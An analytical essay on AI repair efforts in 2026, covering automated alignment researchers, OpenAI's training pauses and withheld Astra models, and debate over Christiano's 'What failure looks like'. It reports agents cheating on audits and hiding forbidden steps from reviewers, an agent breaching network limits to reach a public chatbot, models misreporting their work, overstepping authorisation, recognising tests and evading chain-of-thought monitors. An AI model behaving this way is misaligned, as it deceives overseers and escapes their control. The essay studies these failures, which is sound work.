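In the study's one trial on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, measuring its progress with an automated audit called Petri. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72 per cent. However, Sonnet had been optimising for the audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

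The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs survived further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because models learn exploits in that kind of training. A developer might repair a model in two days and then undo the repair in the next training run.

Some of the automated researchers cheated too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had rescored the same model, hoping for a luckier result. If a score has a standard error of three points, the best of ten repeat scores will on average be about 4.6 points too high. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

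### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's pauses are a good test of whether a developer will take time for repairs and how well those repairs work.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In the meantime, it isolated its training systems more thoroughly and built a new monitor. A lightweight classifier reads the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to slower investigators that use more resources. If the monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

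On 20 September, an agent in a training run without internet access found a gap in the network's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in the Hugging Face case, where the company needed nearly eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

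OpenAI paused training again for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. After the summer's incident, OpenAI had cut many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services. The first repairs had therefore left much undone, though OpenAI says the agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

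Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then OpenAI had also reviewed its agents' past behaviour, found unauthorised activity linked to them, and told more than 100 organisations about it. Many of those incidents had presumably gone unnoticed when they happened.

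OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for its frontier models, and gave the current state of alignment research as one of its reasons. This is a sensible precaution but probably an expensive one, because many of the tasks that customers want agents to do require the internet. Despite its scale, it is a local repair, because it limits what a model can reach in training without making the model less likely to try to reach it. That tendency will matter again once customers connect the model to the internet.

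### The model OpenAI withheld and the one it released

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking first. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

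This case fits the optimistic argument. OpenAI staff tested a model, recognised a problem before release, and withheld the model even though it could have made the company a lot of money. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Less encouragingly, fixing an earlier fault may have contributed to the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Greenblatt had complained of a similar habit in Claude. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits.

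For example, suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. In 80 of them it should keep trying, and in the other 20 it should stop and ask the user. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart.

| How often the agent keeps trying | Tasks it wrongly abandons | Tasks in which it oversteps | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| 90% of the time | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Training the agent to be more persistent reduces its mistakes by almost a third, and customers will probably notice that it finishes more work. But the agent also oversteps more often, and those mistakes may be far more harmful. To reduce both unfinished work and overstepping, the developer has to teach the agent to recognise when to stop, which is harder than rewarding it for finishing.

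OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI must have been under considerable pressure to release something, though this doesn't show that it lowered its standards.

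According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, so the company had at best partly repaired this fault. However, the comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

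GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which may have made its scores look better than they should. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and argues that a similar score from a better model therefore means developers are losing ground. This is plausible, but GPT-6.2 rarely hacked its reward in Gray Swan's tests, which is evidence against it. Mowshowitz could still be right if the model recognised those tests too, but there is no evidence that it did.

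In 2026, OpenAI staff kept finding faults and fixing many of them, but the repair process was under strain. The network repairs in August didn't prevent the escape in September, and the next model the company released still had trouble giving a full account of its work. Each round of repairs took weeks, and a more capable model was usually on its way before it was clear that the last round had worked.

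### When patches stop working

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes how such a process could eventually fail. In this scenario, people put AI systems in charge of more and more of society and judge them by things that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime. When a measure goes wrong, people notice, improve it and forbid the worst abuses. This works for a while, but as the systems become more complex, people can no longer devise the corrections themselves. They hand that job to AI systems too, and have to judge the corrections by another measure. By the time the measures clearly no longer reflect what people want, nobody can take back control.

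Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. In the discussion beneath the essay, he wrote that he expected people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe and, even if they failed, to fix the most obvious faults first. For example, a system that planned to tamper with its sensors would usually pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise as suspicious. The remaining faults would be ones that people couldn't understand.

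Schools, hospitals and car makers have gamed their measures for years, yet people could still expose the gaming and change the rules, so it is unclear why society would lose that power to AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, notes that earlier readers had also been unsure why people wouldn't stop the trend in time. He suggests five obstacles to stopping it and looks for cases in which people did get stuck.

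| Obstacle to correction | How it works | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anyone who gives up the flawed system falls behind | Climate change; the spread of farming; Māori chiefs who needed guns because their rivals had them |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system block new rules | Climate change |
| Ambiguity | The system brings real benefits, and the figures look good | Climate change; early trade between Māori and the British |
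| Dependency | People lose the ability to manage without the system | Farming, after people lost the skills of hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The system itself resists correction | The British in New Zealand, who turned to manipulation, confiscation and force |

These precedents show that competition can trap people in a situation many of them dislike, but they are weaker evidence that AI would do so permanently. Climate change is hard to reverse largely for physical reasons. The British in New Zealand had aims of their own, so that case is relevant only if AI systems come to resist correction. Rohin Shah, a researcher who commented on the post, thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck.

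They also disagreed about whether gaming by AI would be easier to catch. Clarke argued that people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught because outsiders can more or less understand how human institutions work, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that they are easier to interpret than people. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but finding out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post is much harder. Both sides had a point, since developers have learned to read much of a model's internal activity but still can't rely on the model's own explanation.

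In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay in the half-corrected state Christiano described. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the earlier damage. If they had already lost the power to do this, he thought they would soon lose nearly all control.

The automated researchers are an early example of Shulman's hopeful path, especially the trial in which a weaker Claude model improved a stronger one. But they also show how dependency could begin. In the main experiments, Claude proposed the repairs, approved the code, and looked for cheating afterwards. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. In the Anthropic study, people still chose the benchmarks and decided which failures to measure. If they hand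 over those jobs too, they will have no independent way to tell whether the repairs are working.
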